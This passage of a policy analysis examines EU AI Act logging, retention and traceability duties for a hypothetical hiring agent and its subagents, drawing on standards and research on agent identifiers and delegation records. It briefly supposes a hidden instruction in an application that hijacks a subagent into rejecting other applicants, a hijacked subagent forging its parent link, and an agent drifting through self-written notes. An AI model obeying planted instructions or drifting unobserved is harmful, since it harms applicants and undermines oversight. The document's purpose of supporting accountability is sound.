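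It would be hard to argue that the phrase "technically allow" lets a vendor sell a system with logging switched off, because the recording has to be automatic and other articles require companies to keep the resulting logs.

### Who must keep the logs

*Article 19* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, places a matching duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

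Each duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If vendor A runs the hiring agent on its own servers, vendor A controls the full log, and the employer may have little to keep. If the employer runs the software on its own machines, the employer controls the log, and vendor A may have little to keep. The limit is reasonable because nobody can keep logs they can't access, but it means the Act does not guarantee that both parties will have a copy.

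Neither article defines "control". This could matter under the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026, in which customers hold the data. Suppose vendor A stores the log, but only the employer has the encryption key. Each could deny controlling the log, vendor A because it cannot read it and the employer because it cannot delete it or prevent its deletion. The safest course is for their contract to name the company that keeps the log and give the other a right to obtain it.

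*Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, whereas someone who runs an agent on personal hardware is provider, deployer and overseer at once. This is a fair objection for a small business that builds its own hiring agent, because the business would have to create and keep logs that could be used as evidence against it. The objection is weaker for personal use, where the user is not a deployer and most agents would not be high-risk.

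Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions for use, so an employer that stores every log but never looks at the hiring agent's activity is in breach. If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must separately report any serious incident.

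If EU financial services law regulates the internal governance of a bank, insurer or other financial institution, the institution keeps its AI logs with the documents that this law requires and fulfils the general monitoring duty by following the law's governance rules. The wording is not limited to financial uses of AI, so it seems to cover a bank that hires staff with vendor A's agent. Depending on the financial rules, the logs might then last much longer than six months, which could leave an applicant to a bank better off than an applicant to a supermarket.

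### An applicant who complains after seven months

The hiring round in the sample log took place in March 2026, before any of these duties applied. Suppose instead that it takes place in March 2028, the Act fully covers vendor A's product, and vendor A deletes each entry after exactly six months. The Act does not specify when the retention period starts, but the natural reading is the day the system generated the entry.

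| Event | Date | End of the six months |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter writes the request | 6 March 2028 | 6 September 2028 |
| A subagent marks the applicant as unsuitable | 9 March 2028 | 9 September 2028 |
| The hiring agent sends the rejection email | 3 April 2028 | 3 October 2028 |
| The applicant complains | 3 November 2028 | |

The applicant complains seven months after the rejection and finds that all three entries have been deleted. If six months was an appropriate period, vendor A has done nothing wrong. Because the oldest entries are deleted first, an applicant who complained on 20 September would still find the record of the rejection email, but not the records of the request and the false match, which matter much more.

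The applicant's best argument is that six months is only a minimum. People may need time to learn that an AI system was involved, to suspect a mistake and to find advice. If national law gave them a year to bring a discrimination claim, a company that deleted the evidence after six months would struggle to defend that period as appropriate. Vendor A could reply that the log contains the job histories of 4,000 people, most of whom will never complain, and that data protection law discourages it from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

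The words "unless provided otherwise" allow other law to shorten the retention period as well as lengthen it, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular. The aai-institute guide's advice to keep logs for the longer of two conflicting periods is therefore too simple. For recruitment, a sensible solution would be to keep the entries for at least as long as an applicant can sue, but to restrict access to them once the vacancy is filled.

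An early complaint does not guarantee that logs will be kept either, because neither retention article expressly requires a company to stop deleting them when it learns of a dispute, although other law may. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies extend retention when an investigation begins, which would fill this gap. Vendor C's log has a separate retention period, which depends on whether vendor C's system is itself high-risk.

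### Access for authorities, and fines

The logging articles give the applicant no right to see the logs. Article 21, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to its automatically generated logs on reasoned request, but only to the extent that the provider controls them. Deployers must cooperate with authorities' actions under the Act, but Article 26 does not mention handing over logs.

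An applicant who suspects discrimination could go to the national equality body. Under the July amendments, that body can ask the market surveillance authority for information that companies create or keep under the Act. Where necessary, the authority must obtain the information from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The applicant can therefore get indirect help from a body with legal powers, but the request has to pass through two public bodies while the six-month retention period is running.

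Data protection law may offer a more direct route, because it gives people a right to access data about themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that exercising this right becomes complicated when several companies process the data, since they have no shared way to combine the evidence. The applicant might have to send separate requests to the employer and to vendors A and C.

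The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to order a company to retain any data the office needs to assess compliance. Such an order could keep logs from being deleted, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises. Those are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If lab B sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office could order lab B to preserve the logs. Vendor A builds on another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise it.

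Providers that breach their duties under Article 16 and deployers that breach theirs under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The provider's duties under Article 16 include meeting Article 12. *Right to History* cites a maximum of €35 million or 7%, but that maximum applies to practices the Act bans.

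The Omnibus reduced the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business, to the lower of the two amounts. If vendor A were such a company with a turnover of €100 million, it would risk a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million. National authorities may also issue warnings and use other non-monetary measures.

### What the Act has in place of an agent identifier

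The Act does not require agents to have identifiers. It uses several other means to tell people and authorities about an AI system:

- The provider's name. Article 16, in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to put their name on a high-risk system or, if that is impossible, on its packaging or documentation. The employer would see vendor A's name, but the applicant might not.
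- The EU database. Providers register high-risk systems of the Annex III kind, with some exceptions. A public authority must check that a system is registered before using it, but Article 26 sets no such condition for a private employer.
- Disclosure under Article 50. People who interact with an AI system must be able to learn that they are doing so, and providers must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect.
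- Notice of a decision. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using such a system.

All of these identify a product or a type of technology rather than an individual instance. The database entry for vendor A's hiring agent would be the same for every employer, and the notice to the applicant would be true whichever of the 40 subagents had read the application. These measures also do little to reveal vendor C's involvement, because the notice concerns the system the employer uses and need not list the services that system calls.

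Article 50 has the widest reach because it also covers agents that are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent affects many people besides its user, such as the recipients of its emails. They add that disclosure fails if an attacker can impersonate the agent, because the recipient cannot tell which system is writing. Article 50 requires a kind of label, but not the signature or key that would let the recipient verify where a message came from.

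Article 12's logging requirement may still lead vendors to use instance identifiers. It calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a hiring log that mixed up 41 instances would do little to show why some applicants were treated differently. Vendor A therefore has a good legal reason to number its agents internally. Article 12 does not require it to show the numbers to vendor C, the applicant or anyone else outside the company, except an authority that requests the logs.

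### Application dates and unfinished standards

These high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Its stated reasons are that standards and guidance were late and that countries were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of content-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

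Older systems could avoid the logging duties for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. The Omnibus explains that the date of the first unit counts, so later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design is unchanged. Vendor A could put version 4.2 on sale in November 2027 and keep selling it to new employers in 2029 without complying with Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems that only private employers use have no such deadline.

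An agent product would probably lose this protection sooner than a simpler program would, because vendors often replace the underlying model, add tools and change how the agent uses them. But the Omnibus does not define which changes are significant, and a vendor has an incentive to describe a new model as a routine update.

Companies also lack finished standards for the logs themselves. Two are in preparation:

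| Standard | What it covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs in AI systems | Final international draft by June 2026; European edition forecast for 14 June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | European requirements and guidance on logging, linked to the Act | Formal consultation from 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |

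According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO, the international standards body, supplies the technical foundation, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC build on it with their own standard, which they map to the Act's requirements. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements, but following the ISO document alone gives no such presumption.

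The international standard is further along than the European text. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and lists the European text as a final draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, companies are meant to use the standard with a risk management system. So even when the standard is finished, vendor A will probably still have to decide which hiring risks call for a log entry.

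The forecast dates come from CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entries for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies had earlier aimed to finish by the end of 2026. If the forecast dates hold, providers will have about six months between publication and the first deadline, which is tight for a company that must redesign its logs and have the product assessed. A provider can comply without following a standard, but it must then show by other means that its logs are good enough.

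How much the standards will help with agents is also uncertain. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which the Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The European Commission still calls its thinking about agents preliminary, but the Omnibus requires it to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12, and on the duties of deployers.

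### Whether ordinary system logs are enough

A paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argues that the usual kind of log cannot satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems make high-risk decisions together. In *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, the usual kind means a log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper calls such logs "conformance-insufficient" because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, and not from a single bad output. It proposes a minimum set of further entries, which might look like this in the hiring case:

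- Authority transitions: when the power to reject applicants passed from the recruiter to the agent.
- Declared and observed role: vendor A describes the agent as an adviser, but it sends rejections itself.
- Oversight checkpoints: whether a recruiter opened the application before approving the rejection.
- Repair episodes: what the recruiter and the agent did after somebody noticed an earlier false match.
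- Grounding signals: whether the recruiter and the agent had the same understanding of "a serious record".
- Final decision ownership: who was responsible for the rejection.

The extra entries would help an investigator, who can't tell from the sample log entry whether a recruiter reviewed carefully or just clicked "accept" 3,950 times. The paper applies its schema to an invented hiring workflow and to the Air Canada chatbot case. These examples illustrate what the extra entries would add, but don't establish that the law requires them.

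The wording of Article 12 only partly supports the claim. The article requires logging of "events relevant for" its three purposes and doesn't mention roles, shared understanding or ownership of decisions. It requires a record of the people who verified a result, but only in the minimum list for biometric systems. Lawmakers could have put that item in the general rule if they had wanted every high-risk system to record its human reviewers. A defender of the paper could answer that a minimum for biometric systems doesn't exempt other high-risk systems from recording whatever their own risks make relevant.

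*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and bases the need for richer records mainly on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A company could comply with the letter of the logging rule and still be unable to show that anyone could have overseen a particular decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also separates the two duties. It quotes a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, which is more explicit than Article 12 and calls for logs of security-critical actions to include who approved each action and when.

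*Traccia* (2026) presents a much more optimistic view of ordinary logs. It describes a platform that turns the technical traces of a running AI system into compliance records without requiring special code from developers. But its example goes beyond ordinary logs by adding a session, a risk class and fingerprints of the input and output to each trace. It also includes a separate review step, close to an oversight checkpoint, that records who approved a decision and any comments.

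*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that installed Langfuse, a common tool for tracing what language models do. The firm judged that the traces would help it identify risks and monitor the product after sale, two of Article 12's purposes, but rated its compliance as only partial. The traces showed which customer organisation had used the system but not who had overseen it. The paper treats this as a gap under the rule for biometric systems, which would not apply to a hiring agent. It also warns that recording overseers' identities may conflict with their privacy.

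The ICML paper's claim therefore seems correct for some systems but too broad as a general account of what Article 12 requires. If vendor A's safety case depends on a recruiter reviewing every rejection, a missing review is a situation that may put applicants at risk, and the system should be able to record it. By the same reasoning, vendor A wouldn't have to log whether the recruiter and the agent understood each other. No court can settle the question soon, because the duty doesn't apply to anyone yet.

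Even the extra entries might not be enough when the evidence is spread across several agents' logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a common way of tracing decisions between agents but leaves its formal specification to future work.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An agent can also change in ways that a log of individual actions doesn't make obvious. Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes between vacancies. After one recruiter confirms several matches, it writes, "Possible matches from vendor C are usually right." A year later it rejects almost everyone with a possible match, although vendor A has not changed the model or the code.

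Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market. They distinguish three kinds of change. Choosing tools from a documented list, or using information from the current session, is normal behaviour if the provider foresaw and tested it. Retraining the model on data from real use may be a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The hardest case is behaviour that nobody planned, such as a new way of combining tools or a memory that gradually changes how the agent works.

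They argue that the provider assessed the agent's behaviour before sale and must be able to show that it still behaves within those limits. A provider that can't tell a lasting change from ordinary random variation can't show this, and so fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and triggering a review when the difference passes a threshold.

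Article 12 supports an important part of this, since it mentions situations that may lead to a substantial modification. If a log omitted changes to the hiring agent's memory, the drift in the example would be very hard to explain, because an investigator might see hundreds of similar rejections without finding the note that caused them.

The conclusion is still too strong in some respects. Nannini and colleagues called it the current legal position in April 2026, but the logging requirements will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, an agent already on sale by then could drift without becoming subject to them, unless the drift counted as a significant change to its design. A note that the agent writes to itself may well not count as one.

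Much also depends on what "untraceable" means. A system whose changes nobody can trace fails a traceability requirement almost by definition. It is harder to decide how much drift a provider must be able to detect, because the Act requires only that traceability suit the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that good methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist. If regulators demanded proof that providers can detect drift anyway, they would exclude many agents that work well.

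A simpler option is for Vendor A to clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, fix the model version, and allow only tools it has tested. The agent would lose some useful experience, but it would have far fewer ways to drift, and the log of one vacancy would contain most of what an investigator needs to explain its behaviour. That seems worthwhile in recruitment, where employers should treat applicants consistently.

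## Subagents created during a task

Even the log of a single vacancy covers the hiring agent and its 40 subagents. Vendor A runs all of them, so it can decide how to identify them without consulting another company. It could let them all use the hiring agent's identifier, or give each its own identifier with a parent link, which names the agent that created it. With separate identifiers, it could also give each subagent a credential with narrower permissions than the hiring agent has.

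### Three arrangements for the 40 subagents

Sharing one identifier takes the least work. Every subagent presents `vendorA-hiring-4.2:7f3c91`, and if vendor C reports a problem, vendor A can look up the employer. An investigator can still find the entries about application 2,318 if the log includes application numbers, but can't tell what else the same subagent read. If application 2,305 contained a hidden instruction to mark everybody else as unsuitable, it would mainly have endangered applicants whose files went to the same subagent, but the investigator couldn't identify them among the 4,000. If one subagent floods vendor C with requests, vendor C can only block all 41 agents or none.

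If subagent `c05e18` has its own identifier, the investigator can list the 100 applications it read and look for other odd results. The parent link leads to the hiring agent, whose log contains the instructions it wrote. Links from the hiring agent to its subagents let the investigator check whether the other 39 also treated possible matches as certain, and help vendor A stop all the subagents.

Vendor A's platform should write the parent link, because a hijacked subagent could name a false parent. Each link covers only one step, so if a subagent creates a helper and vendor A later deletes the subagent's record, nothing connects the helper to the hiring agent unless every record also names the agent at the top of the chain.

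A parent link shows where a subagent came from, but not what it was allowed to do. Under the third arrangement, `c05e18` might hold a credential that lets it read applications 2,301 to 2,400 and order checks on those applicants until six o'clock. Vendor C could refuse a request to check anyone else. An investigator could also tell whether a subagent had exceeded its permissions or vendor A had given it too much freedom. The credential would not have prevented the false match, because the subagent had permission to order that check and to mark the applicant.

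| What the investigator wants to know | Shared identifier | Own identifier and parent link | Narrower credential as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which subagent marked the applicant? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which other applicants did that subagent handle? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What was that subagent allowed to do? | Only the hiring agent's limits | Only the hiring agent's limits | Yes |
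| Did it interpret the answer correctly? | Only if the log has the full answer | Only if the log has the full answer | Only if the log has the full answer |

Chan and colleagues illustrate parent links with a telephone scam. A user's agent creates several subagents, possibly at different hosting companies, and each makes scam calls. The telephone service stores each subagent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user, perhaps after getting a warrant for the hosting companies' logs. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so the links might only save time. The links would be more useful in the hiring case, because all 40 subagents might share vendor A's internet address.

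### When a hosting company should issue a new ID

Instances can also be saved, copied, combined and retrained. *IDs for AI Systems* has a rule for each situation that a hosting company can detect:

| What happens | Proposed rule | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new instance | New ID | A recruiter opens a vacancy |
| A user reloads a saved instance | Keep the original ID, or issue a new one that links to it | The recruiter returns to last week's session |
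| A user regenerates an answer and continues with both versions | A separate ID for each branch, linked to the ancestor's ID | The recruiter asks for a second shortlist and works on both |
| Existing instances form a composite | New ID, which can link to those of its parts | Two hiring agents debate the borderline applicants and give a joint answer |
| Someone fine-tunes the system | New system identifier, linked to the old one | Vendor A retrains version 4.2 on one employer's past decisions |

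A reloaded instance keeps its ID because its earlier context and any earlier incidents still help to explain its behaviour. Branches need separate IDs because, after they split, they don't affect each other unless they interact or change something they share. A composite needs its own ID because the original instances can keep running alongside it. Chan and colleagues think including a description of the fine-tuning data in the ID might be useful, but warn that it could conflict with users' privacy expectations.

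Under these rules, a subagent would normally count as a new instance with a link to its ancestor. But if vendor A starts each subagent with a copy of everything the hiring agent has read, the subagent is closer to a branch. This difference matters to an investigator because a misleading note or hidden instruction in the hiring agent's context would then be in all 40 copies.

A problem in one branch can also be evidence of problems in another. If one subagent misreads vendor C's answers, the other 39 probably do too, since they have similar instructions and run on the same model. The paper leaves open how much of this information an ID should include. For the hiring round, it would be enough to record any incident under the hiring agent's ID, where someone examining any of the subagents would find it.

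#### Copied inputs and home-made composites

Chan and colleagues acknowledge two gaps, both of which arise because the hosting company sees only what happens on its own system. A user can avoid the link to an earlier instance by copying its inputs into a new one by hand. For example, a recruiter whose hiring agent had a record of faults could paste its instructions and notes into a fresh session, which would behave much like the old one but have a clean record. The hosting company could look for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. Recruitment might qualify, but recruiters also reuse old job descriptions for innocent reasons, so many of the matches would not be evidence of evasion.

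The other gap is composites that users build themselves. An employer could write a short program that sends each application to two of vendor A's agents and rejects any applicant whom either agent marks down. Vendor A would see two unrelated sessions. The program that makes the decision would have no ID, and the two agents' IDs would not refer to each other.

For systems that users run themselves, the paper suggests an automated service that would issue IDs much as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. The employer's program could request an ID from such a service, but an employer that wanted to hide something presumably wouldn't request one. Recording both agents' identifiers beside each decision in the employer's own log would be more dependable, and an employer with duties under the AI Act would have some reason to do this.

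### How authority narrows from agent to subagent

A narrower credential raises the question of how narrow it should be. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, answers that a subagent's authority is the intersection of its own permissions and those of everyone above it. If the chain consists of p₀, p₁ and so on down to pₖ, then:

`authority at level k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)`

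An action is allowed only if every party in the chain may perform it. In the hiring case, the calculation might look like this:

| | Read applications | Order checks | Send rejections | Make offers | Open payroll files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hiring agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent's own settings | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Result for the subagent** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

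Vendor A has mistakenly given the subagent access to payroll files, but the subagent cannot use it because neither the recruiter nor the hiring agent has that access. If the subagent creates a helper, the helper's permissions form one more set in the intersection. Another set can remove permitted actions but never add any, so authority cannot grow as a task moves down the chain. If the helper's only permission is to send rejections, the intersection is empty and the framework does not proceed.

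Some tasks have more than one principal. A company might require both the recruiter and a privacy officer to approve background checks, or accept approval from any one of three senior recruiters. Besanson calls these "all-of" and "any-of" authority and makes all-of the default, because an agent that needs only one person's approval may bypass someone with a veto. This choice sets the authority at the top of the chain, which then narrows as before.

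The formula follows one chain at a time, which creates a problem for shared limits. If the recruiter allows 200 background checks, each of the 40 subagents inherits a limit of 200, and together they could order 8,000. Another of Besanson's rules would help. When a subagent lacks the information to test a rule, the lowest level above it that has the information runs the test. A subagent doesn't know how many background checks the others have ordered, so the hiring agent must keep count. The hiring agent would also have to test a rule against disproportionately rejecting older applicants, because a subagent that has read 100 applications can't see the pattern in 4,000. A subagent that has no time to run the tests it inherits must refuse the task rather than skip them.

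Besanson tested the wider framework on a simulated purchasing task, where it blocked every forbidden action as long as the rules were exact, but real permissions are often inexact. The intersection works well for "may open payroll files", but two agents could both have permission to "reject unsuitable applicants" and disagree about who is unsuitable. The intersection also doesn't establish that the employer agreed to the use of subagents, which the US bill's rule on onward delegation might require.

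An investigator can repeat the calculation only if vendor A has saved all permissions as they stood at the time. If it saves only current settings and gives the hiring agent new powers in April, nobody can tell whether a subagent exceeded its authority in March. Besanson also wants the records to form a tree, with each subagent's entries attached to the step that started it. A single chronological list would mix the entries of 40 subagents and hide which instruction each one was following.

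### Which actions belonged to which task

Suppose the hiring agent is now recruiting an accountant and a delivery driver at the same time, and one person has applied for both jobs. The employer wants to know about driving bans only for the driver's job. The log shows that the agent opened the applicant's file twice and ordered two background checks. If the log doesn't include the vacancy, an investigator can't be sure which job each check was for.

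Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that this problem is general. They work at Splunk, a company that sells software for analysing logs. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, which may outlive any single run of the agent. The proof uses five objects:

- *E* is the set of recorded events, such as opening a file or ordering a check.
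- *R*-causal is the set of links that show which event triggered which. Tracing software creates them by passing an identifier from step to step, and events with the same identifier form a trace.
- *attr* gives each event's own details, such as the time, agent, tool and result.
- *D* is the set of delegations, here the two vacancies.
- *R*-auth matches each event to the delegation under which it happened. Standard logs and traces do not contain it.

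The first three objects do not, in general, determine the last one. If a log has at least two events and there are two delegations, the events can be divided between the delegations in more than one way. By assumption, nothing in the log depends on the division, so each division is consistent with the same log, and no method that uses only the log can identify the correct one.

In the hiring example, each file reading might share a trace with one of the checks, but even then each trace might not correspond to one vacancy. The agent might have opened the file twice for the accountant's job and ordered both checks for the driver's job, repeating the second after an error. Mishra and Sharad's example has the same structure, with six events that one could group by trace or by tool.

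When an agent creates subagents, a trace of which step triggered which can't reliably show the authority under which each step ran. One delegation can cover steps that didn't trigger each other, such as 40 subagents reading files in parallel, and one step can trigger another that runs under a different grant of authority. Session numbers don't solve the problem either, because subagents may run in separate sessions, a retry may start a new session, and a plain session number can't show that one delegation came from another.

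The proof is short because it assumes that no logged detail reveals the delegation, which is often untrue. An employer with only one vacancy has nothing to confuse, and a vacancy number in every entry would remove the doubt in the example. The result is still useful because it shows that computing power and clever analysis can't always reconstruct missing information later, so somebody has to record it when the action happens.

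#### A gateway that records the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It works in four steps:

1. When a user delegates a task, the gateway creates a delegation ID and ties it to the user's verified identity.
2. It attaches that ID to every tool call that an agent or subagent makes under the delegation.
3. It translates each tool's own commands into common terms, such as "read", "write", "share" and "invoke", so that an investigator can search across tools.
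4. If a call arrives without a delegation, it records the delegation as unknown instead of leaving the field blank.

An agent can't assign its actions to somebody else's task, because the gateway accepts only IDs it has created or checked. The gateway doesn't record prompts, the content that tools return, or any action that bypasses it. Its records would show that the subagent called vendor C for the driver vacancy, but not that the answer was only a "possible match", so vendor A would still need a full activity log.

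The minimum format can leave subagents unidentified. Each entry must include the time, an event ID, the delegation, the user, the agent, the tool and the action. The "agent" can be a general name such as "research-agent", while the ID of the particular instance is optional. The link to a parent delegation is also optional, as is an entry for the creation of a subagent. A log could therefore comply with the format and show that the driver vacancy led to a check without showing which of the 40 subagents ordered it. A hiring log needs both a delegation ID and a parent link because they record different things.

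#### What the measurements show

Mishra and Sharad compared their method with three others on synthetic data for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. One method grouped events by trace, another grouped events that happened close together, and a hybrid combined the two with details such as the user and tool. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier. The table gives the median results for the two simpler methods:

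| Simulated work | Separate traces or fragments per delegation | Share of a delegation's events found by trace | Groupings that fit the log, using time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading across several tools | 35 | 6% | 169 |
| Several agents, with onward delegation | 1 | 100% | 10,856 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 55 | 4% | 130 |

These are the figures in the paper's results table. Its text wrongly credits the 10,856 to grouping by trace.

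Traces failed badly in two of the three cases, because each delegation was scattered over dozens of fragments. The hybrid found all the events at the median in every case, but the number of groupings that fitted the log ranged from 1,107 to 107,718. Finding all the events is also a weak test, because it doesn't penalize a method for including events from another delegation. A method that put every event in the log into one group would pass.

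Grouping by trace did well in the second case, which most resembles the hiring round, though it still missed at least half of the events in the worst 5% of delegations. The simulation gave each delegation a single connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence. But vendor A runs all 40 subagents and could do the same deliberately by passing one trace identifier to all of them. Careful tracing within one company's system may therefore do much of what the gateway does, as long as each vacancy has its own trace.

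The proposed method scored perfectly for every event that passed through the gateway, but this was guaranteed because it recorded the answer in advance. The experiment measures how badly the alternatives fail under conditions designed to make them fail, but it doesn't measure how often real investigations go wrong.

The overhead was small in a separate test with about 70,000 events from real tool calls. Entries grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. If each of the 4,000 applications produced ten events, the extra data would come to about 10 megabytes. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overheads in large systems. They also estimate that an investigator's search would take one to three steps instead of six to 14.

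### One system or 41 under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to a "system", so their scope depends on whether the hiring agent and its subagents count as one system or 41. If they counted as separate systems, vendor A might argue that a subagent that only summarises CVs performs a minor preparatory task and is exempt from the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject that argument. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, they count as a single system for classification. The draft applies this rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions in support of a high-risk purpose. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the whole configuration influences key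 aspects of the decision. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up their systems.

On this reading, the 40 subagents clearly belong to one system because their marks determine the shortlist. The draft makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed into the assessment of an individual case. A subagent that books interview rooms might qualify, but one that summarises CVs would not if the hiring agent relied on its summaries.

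A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the single-system approach a "particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems become more common. BSA, a software industry group, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that a company that makes a low-risk tool could face high-risk duties because a customer built it into something else. It also says that terms like "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are too vague to apply. The first objection has some force for a company that sells a general CV parser, but little for vendor A, which designs the hiring agent and its subagents together. The second applies to vendor A too, since it would have to guess how much influence a summary can have before that influence counts as "material".

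The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Whether the log must record a subagent's creation

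Article 12 requires a record of events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring. It doesn't mention subagents, so creating one has to be recorded only if it counts as a relevant event.

The case for a duty to log the creation of subagents starts from the draft guidelines. If the subagents are part of the high-risk system, then so are the events that involve them, and the provider can't treat the subagents as outside software. Risks also often arise when an agent creates subagents. The hiring agent might change "a serious record" to "any record" in one subagent's instructions but not in the others'. Without a log entry for that step, vendor A might notice a high rejection rate but struggle to find its cause. An employer that monitors the agent would also want to know if it suddenly created 400 subagents instead of 40, since no recruiter could properly review that much work.

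A vendor could draw the opposite conclusion from the single-system argument. If everything is one system, starting a subagent is an internal step, like an ordinary program opening another process, and few people would expect a compliance log to list those. The Act prescribes specific log entries only for certain biometric systems. The European Commission also limits the draft guidelines to which systems are high-risk and plans separate guidance on the requirements, so it would be a stretch to derive a logging rule from the draft. The European logging standard might settle the matter once it is finished.

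Whether Article 12 requires a record of how subagents were created seems to depend on how much they can differ. If vendor A's software always starts 40 identical subagents with fixed instructions, recording their creation adds almost no information, and a record of each decision may be enough. If the hiring agent writes the instructions and chooses the tools for each subagent, as it does here, those choices can put applicants at risk, and Article 12 probably requires a record of them.

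A parent link and a copy of the instructions in the subagent's first log entry could replace a separate "creation" entry, but a subagent that failed before writing anything would then leave no trace. Forty short entries add little to the records of 4,000 applications, so a vendor would find it hard to justify omitting them on grounds of cost.

### When a new subagent or tool is a substantial modification

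Under Article 3(23), only an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification, so a new subagent is not one merely because it is new. Some cases seem fairly clear:

- The hiring agent creates a 41st subagent from the usual template because more people applied than expected. Vendor A foresaw this, so nothing has changed in the legal sense.
- A subagent uses a second background-check service that vendor A tested and listed in its documentation. This is also planned behaviour.
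- Vendor A adds an untested tool that scores applicants' voices in recorded interviews. The change is unplanned and could affect accuracy and bias, so it probably is a substantial modification.
- The employer sets the agent to judge which existing staff deserve promotion. If vendor A assessed it only for recruitment, this changes the intended purpose.

A change that the agent makes by itself is harder to classify. Suppose the hiring agent decides that CVs are unreliable and writes instructions for a new kind of subagent, which searches applicants' social media. Vendor A never assessed this kind of subagent, and it could easily introduce bias. The definition refers to "a change" without specifying who must make it, so the agent's own action might count. But the subagent may last only four minutes, and one strange episode looks more like a malfunction than a change to the product. The argument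 for counting it as a change is much stronger if the agent saves the instructions and uses them for every later vacancy. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run.

It is also unclear who would be responsible. The European Commission explains that a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. BSA reads the article as making that party solely responsible. This works well if the employer connects a social media tool itself. But if the recruiter only wrote "find out what these people are really like" and the agent did the rest, it seems unfair to treat the employer as the provider, especially since vendor A chose to let the agent create new kinds of subagents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article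 25, which could address this.

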